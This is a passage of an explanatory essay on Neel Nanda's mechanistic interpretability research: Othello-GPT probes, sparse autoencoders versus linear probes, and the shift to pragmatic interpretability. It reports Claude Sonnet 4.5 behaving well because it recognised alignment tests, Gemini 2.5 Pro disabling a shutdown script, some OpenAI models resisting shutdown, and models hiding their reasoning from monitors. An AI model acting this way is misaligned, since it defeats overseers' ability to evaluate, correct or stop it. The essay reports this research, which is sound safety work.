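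Nanda spent about 20 hours investigating and published *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* in March 2023. He found that the network was tracking which pieces belonged to the player about to move. The clue was a neuron that responded to a white piece on one square and a black piece on another on odd-numbered moves, and to the same squares with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves.

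Suppose it stores +1 for that player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's:

| Player to move | Black piece | White piece |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

Othello-GPT has an internal number for each square that is higher when the piece there belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe for black pieces has to give this number a fixed weight. A positive weight works when Black is about to move but fails when White is, and a negative weight does the reverse. A nonlinear probe can take the turn into account. Nanda found that linear probes worked if he labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

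Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested this more systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The linear probe's error rate was about 25% with the original labels and as low as 0.4% with the new ones, compared with 1.3% for the best nonlinear probe using the original labels. Wattenberg, who had co-written the first study, had expected the representation to be nonlinear, whereas Olah had predicted an underlying linear one.

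The researchers also checked that the network used this information. They changed the colour of a piece in its internal board by adding a direction to its activations, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the earlier study's more complicated editing method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear board state and changed the network's moves by editing that state at certain layers.

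From about halfway through a game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board became fully correct. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules might be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed the late-game moves, so the network may use both the board and simpler rules.

Nanda called his result only moderate evidence that models in general use linear representations. Othello is much simpler than language, and he thought the network probably had more capacity than it needed, whereas language models never have enough. His follow-up paper still described the linear representation hypothesis as controversial.

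His own grokking network is an awkward case for the simplest version of the hypothesis. The network arranges numbers around circles, so they don't increase from 0 to 112 along any single direction. A linear probe can recover the cosine and the sine, but identifying a number's position on a circle requires both. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether the feature is the number itself or the cosine and sine that represent it.

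## Advice on what to research, and its revisions

Nanda's advice on what to research is harder to check than his account of the grokking network, which anyone with a laptop could test by retraining the network. Nobody knows what the people who took his advice would have found by working on something else. But he has publicly revised the advice several times, and he and other researchers have since tested some of the reasoning behind it.

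### The 200 open problems

Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022, alongside his first guide for newcomers. He sorted the project ideas into nine categories, each with its own post: toy language models, circuits in real language models, networks trained on algorithms, superposition (when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons), changes during training, techniques and tools, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn.

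Nanda's work on modular addition is a good example of the algorithmic category. The classic example for circuits in real language models was a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They traced which parts of GPT-2 Small complete the sentence about John and Mary that Nanda later used to test attribution patching.

There is little evidence of how many problems people took up. The introduction to the list scored 108 on LessWrong, but none of the nine category posts scored above 40, so many readers may never have reached the problems. A reader made a spreadsheet where people could note what they were working on, but there seems to be no public count of solved problems.

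By July 2024, Nanda had stopped recommending the list, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders. He had also become less enthusiastic about one of its main categories, the search for circuits behind narrow tasks. In that month's reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, he wrote that this work had been very popular in 2023 but that he saw little value in doing more of it manually on small models. He still thought newcomers would gain a lot from studying the John and Mary circuit. The original advice had become outdated because the first few circuits had shown that the method worked, and another one in GPT-2 Small would have added much less.

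### High hopes for SAEs

In the same reading list, Nanda called SAEs one of the most promising tools in the field. He recommended eight papers on them, all from the previous year. Three came from his MATS scholars and a fourth from his team at DeepMind, so he was recommending a line of research he was helping to produce.

Nanda did warn against overestimating sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic had used an SAE to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of its Claude models, and had released a version that constantly brought up the bridge. Nanda wrote that many people concluded from this that they needed an SAE to steer a model, when a plain steering vector or even a prompt might be enough. He also said that if SAEs were as useful as researchers believed, they should beat existing methods in a fair comparison on at least some real tasks.

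In January 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including Nanda, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list compiled jointly by researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research, MIT and several other organisations. Unlike Nanda's 2022 list, it covered SAEs and their flaws.

### The harmful-intent test

Nanda's team ran its own fair test, the results of which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in March 2025. The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, even when a jailbreak disguised it. The researchers also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

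They trained probes on 4,046 examples, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and disguises. For instance, the training prompts included the word-counting trick, while the test prompts included requests to repeat a text in capital letters.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it might pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few interpretable SAE features, such as those for danger or violence, should have been less prone to this.

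Each probe's score was the probability that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE item could not fit the training examples. With about 20 items, the SAE probe fitted them and worked on new prompts of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where it was expected to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

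Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's approximation of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had evidently discarded information that helped identify harmful prompts. The poor result still had more than one possible explanation, since the SAE might have failed to learn the right concepts, or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

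SAEs did help the team find giveaways in the training data. One SAE feature separated the two training sets particularly well because it responded to question marks, and all the questions were in the harmless set. The team removed this and similar giveaways before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe. This made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, although the researchers thought they could have found the giveaways in other ways.

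Other groups were getting similar results. In a study published at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE-based classifiers with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. They used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and also tested scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the SAE-based classifiers did not beat the others in any of these settings. Smith and colleagues read the study slightly more generously, and saw an occasional advantage for SAEs when many labels were wrong.

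Nanda's team decided to deprioritize fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone would not have justified this, but that they were worried by how rarely anyone had found SAEs beating simpler methods. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. In his September 2025 guide, Nanda told newcomers that incremental SAE work was the tail end of a fad.

Nanda's bet on SAEs as a general-purpose tool is the recommendation most likely to have been wrong. He had good reason to want the tool tested, but researchers across the field put thousands of hours into improving SAEs before anyone ran many of the comparisons that would test them.

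### Pragmatic interpretability

Wiblin introduced his 2025 interview with Nanda by reporting that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". On 1 December, Nanda and Smith announced that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering, which aims to explain all or most of a network's computation, to what they called pragmatic interpretability.

A pragmatic researcher starts with a *North Star*, a goal that would help the arrival of human-level AI go well. They then choose a *proxy task*, something they can measure on today's models that should show progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a new method only if these fail. Researchers can also start from curiosity, but Nanda and Smith suggest that they stop after about two weeks to look for a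 task that would confirm their findings. If they still can't find one after a single extension, they should move on.

This was partly a response to the team's 2024 research on SAEs, in which they had judged progress by how accurately an SAE could approximate activations using only a few items. But nobody knew what a given amount of error meant for understanding a model, and Nanda and Smith concluded that they had learned much more from tests on practical tasks.

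Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for test awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the measured rate rose to about 8%.

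The team built the vector much like the happiness vector in Nanda's beginners' exercise, but from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, though researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for this sort of concept. The rise to 8% doesn't prove that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave that often in real use. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and Smith raise this possibility but don't think it happened here.

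The example fits Nanda and Smith's advice on simple methods better than their advice on choosing projects. As they acknowledge, Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if the model were steered towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not very helpful along the way. Nanda and Smith reply that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to find; most of their readers lack both advantages.

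In another case, the researchers investigated a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning and changing its prompt, without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

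### Objections to the new approach

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that choosing work for its foreseeable impact steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might have an impact within ten years.

Nanda and Smith had partly conceded this in advance, writing that undirected research might well produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should keep doing it. But they thought that too many interpretability researchers were already doing it, because they enjoy it, and that one more person would usually achieve more on a practical problem.

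Rohin Shah, a colleague of Nanda's at DeepMind, went further and replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. When Shah questioned him, Ngo clarified that he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. But he thought work without a principled basis could easily backfire, and he was unsure whether most of it did any good overall. Shah thought the total effect was clearly positive. Ngo also named mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed reliably good to him, which helps explain why he was sorry to see a leading team change course.

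David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, gave his answer at a conference workshop that month. The written version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), compared the field to glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice. Spectacles were the practical product, but Galileo pointed his lenses at the sky, where there was nothing useful to look for, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader pointed out that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he was already trying to settle whether the Earth moved. Bau agreed and revised the text.

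The corrected story is closer to Nanda and Smith's advice on exploratory work, because Galileo had a question and an observation that could help answer it. He would still have struggled to name a practical benefit. Bau also disagrees with them about the field's purpose. He thinks its most important purpose is to help people understand more in a world full of capable AI, and he ranks detecting deceptive models below that.

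Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing direction openly when most people do it quietly, but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he had doubts about it. He blamed the field's long enthusiasm on its reverence for Chris Olah. People who replied mostly debated whether exceptional individuals shape history, and did little to settle whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome.

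*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, another early critique besides Hendrycks's, went through Nanda's own list of ways the field might help. One was that interpretability might show how AI systems change as they grow, much as the formation of induction heads had shown that a model can gain an ability suddenly. The essay argued that interpretability was not a good way to predict future systems. These doubts had been published, so people who planned their careers around complete reverse-engineering could have taken them more seriously. The details were harder to foresee. Nanda's team expected SAEs to generalise better than linear probes, and learned that they didn't by running the experiment.

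A newer complaint is that trying to raise scores on tasks can distract researchers from understanding models. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) applies this complaint to tools that translate a model's activations into ordinary language. Such a tool might report that a model was thinking about being tested when nothing in its activations represents that. The essay asks researchers to be honest about whether they want to understand the model or improve a score.

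Nanda and Smith had argued that a task can itself test understanding. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. Nanda's 2026 posts on activation-reading tools continue in this direction. For example, a tool that made up its explanations should do badly on WorkspaceBench. But it might still score well by guessing a model's likely intermediate steps instead of reading them from the activations, which is the sort of gap between score and understanding that the essay warns about.

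### How the advice looks in 2026

The case against judging SAEs by their approximation error has become stronger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of SAE to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four types found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth found 43%.

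The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These did almost as well as normal SAEs on the standard tests:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of items | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

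A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. This doesn't mean that SAEs learn nothing, because the version that matched normal SAEs on interpretability could still turn each dictionary item by up to about 37° from its random starting direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

Some of the 2024 enthusiasm for SAEs has lasted, but for a narrower role. Peng and colleagues, in a paper at ICML 2026, argue that the failures came from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, and so could collect examples and train a probe. An SAE is more useful when they don't know what to look for. For example, researchers have used SAEs to search for concepts that predict which news headlines people will click on. They can test any candidate concept on new headlines, so it doesn't matter much whether the SAE has found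 the model's true building blocks. Nanda and Smith also came to see SAEs as tools for discovery.

Other researchers now question whether the field needed SAEs to untangle neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's activations as SAEs do. Cammarata argues more broadly for studying neurons directly. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model studied in much of the field's early work, were easy to interpret. He reports that 99–100% of them are when the model uses later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

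In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

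If this holds up, it supports Nanda's decision to move away from SAEs but weakens one of his reasons for giving up on ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda and Smith had listed superposition among the obstacles that made it far from achievable, and that obstacle is smaller if networks are less tangled than researchers thought.

Size is still a problem, because even if each neuron is readable, someone explaining a large model would have far more of them to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse and predictable. In one model, they could switch off all but about 8% of the neurons they tested for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise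 in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples compete with neurons as well as with SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than these classifiers. Nanda's advice to try a simple probe first still looks sound when a researcher knows what to detect and has the labels.

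Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted from trying to fully understand networks towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. This is a notable endorsement of the approach, though not an entirely independent one, since Lindsey gave feedback on Nanda and Smith's post and his team supplied its main example.

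One of Lindsey's reasons also suggests that the newer advice about written reasoning may not last. Nanda and Smith praised written reasoning as a remarkably convenient source of evidence, and it was all they needed to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. A year later, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. As models write out less of their reasoning, researchers will have to rely more on activations.
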